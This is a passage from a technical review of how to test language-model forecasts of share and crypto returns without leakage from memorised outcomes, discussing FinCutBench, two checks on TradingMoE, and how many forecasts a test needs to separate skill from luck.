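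*FinCutBench* similarly compares four newer models with the older Qwen2.5-72B on sorting 30 shares and funds into three groups by expected return over the coming month. The newer models' average rank correlation relative to the older model was lower after their knowledge boundaries than before their knowledge began to decline. The drop was 0.33 in the United States (p = 0.005) and 0.05 in China, where it was not significant.

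Lost memory cannot fully explain the US result. Without their advantage in knowledge, the newer models should have done about as well as the older one, but their correlations were 0.22 to 0.33 lower. For three of the four, the later period was only July to September 2026, so one episode in which they made similar mistakes could have caused much of the decline. Another reason for caution is that, in the same study, Sol's recall of earnings collapsed after its boundary, but its errors when forecasting earnings from past accounts and company guidance did not grow significantly more than the older model's.

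### Two checks on TradingMoE

Another way to address leakage is to keep the historical test and add checks that recall cannot affect. *TradingMoE* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that adds small trainable modules to a frozen Qwen3.5-9B. The system learns by imitating labels that mark, for each trading day, the five shares with the largest moves and whether to buy each one or sell it short. These labels are therefore computed from outcomes, as an outcome reward is.

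The labels cover March 2021 to March 2023, and the main test runs from June to December 2023. Both periods ended more than two years before Qwen3.5-9B's release in March 2026, so recall of market outcomes could have contributed to both the training and the test. TradingMoE gained 49.08% in that test, compared with 18.19% for the best competing method.

In the first check, Zhou and colleagues ran the system on new share prices from 1 April to 30 June 2026 using paper trading (trading without real money). It beat the selected competitors. The base model was released before this period, so its parameters could not contain the outcomes. However, the trial lasted only about 62 trading days. For one competitor, the researchers used DeepSeek-V3.2 until 23 April and DeepSeek-V4-Pro afterwards, so that competitor's result cannot be attributed to either model alone.

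For the second check, Zhou and colleagues replaced the base model with Qwen2.5-7B, released in September 2024, and repeated a test on 2025 data for ten cryptocurrencies. The return was 68.38%, compared with 73.79% for the newer base model. They conclude that leakage had only a limited effect. The check shows that the crypto profits did not require memory of 2025. But the 5.4-point gap also reflects the models' different sizes and abilities, so it does not measure how much the newer model gained from memory.

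The crypto result is also weak evidence that the system can forecast direction. With the older base model, 50.96% of positions made money. The system held at most five positions a day for 365 days, so the standard error is at least 1.2 percentage points and the result is indistinguishable from chance. The profit must have come from winning positions that gained more than the losing ones lost, and a few large moves can strongly affect such a result. In the 2023 share test, where the model could have recalled outcomes, 57.91% of positions made money. Leakage could explain part of the difference, but so could the change of market, since the system had trained only on shares.

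Neither check covers the 49.08% gain, because Qwen2.5-7B also came out after 2023. Ruling out recall in that test would require a base model released before June 2023. The training labels are older, so the base model would have to predate March 2021 to keep remembered outcomes out of training too.

### How many forecasts a test needs

Clean tests are often short, which makes luck a serious problem. Suppose a model gets the direction right 55% of the time, and a developer wants to distinguish it from a coin toss. With the usual 5% risk of mistaking a coin toss for skill and an 80% chance of detecting real skill, the number of independent forecasts is

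*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

An accuracy of 60% would require only about 190 forecasts, while 52% would require about 4,900.

Because shares tend to move together, a real test needs more forecasts than this. If *m* is the number of shares forecast each day and *ρ* is the correlation between getting one right and getting another right, the necessary number of forecasts increases by a factor of

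1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With 100 shares and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 10.9, so each day's forecasts carry as much information as about nine independent ones. The developer would need 85 trading days, or 8,500 forecasts. Using 1,000 shares would only reduce the number of days to 79. The correlation is likely to be higher for a model that predicts a rise for almost every share than for one that mixes rises and falls.

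Long forecasts also overlap. The last outcomes in Guo and colleagues' test date from 30 September 2026, so all seven of the 126-day tasks in the final period must have as-of dates in March and cover almost the same half-year. Guo and colleagues ran each model three times on the same tasks and averaged the scores, which reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers but adds no new outcomes. They give no confidence intervals.

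Zhou and colleagues trained five versions of TradingMoE from different random starting points, and the versions' returns in the 2023 test ranged from 45.7% to 54.7%. All five traded on the same 138 days, so this range doesn't include the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited set of days. When the researchers resampled blocks of those days for the main version, the 95% confidence interval for its return was 17% to 91%.

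Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods with different as-of dates. A model that correctly guesses the winner of an election may do well on every question that depends on the result, and changing only the dates on which the questions resolve would not remove the effect of that guess. A developer limited to a fixed number of forecasts should therefore spread them over as many as-of dates as possible, even if that means fewer shares per date.
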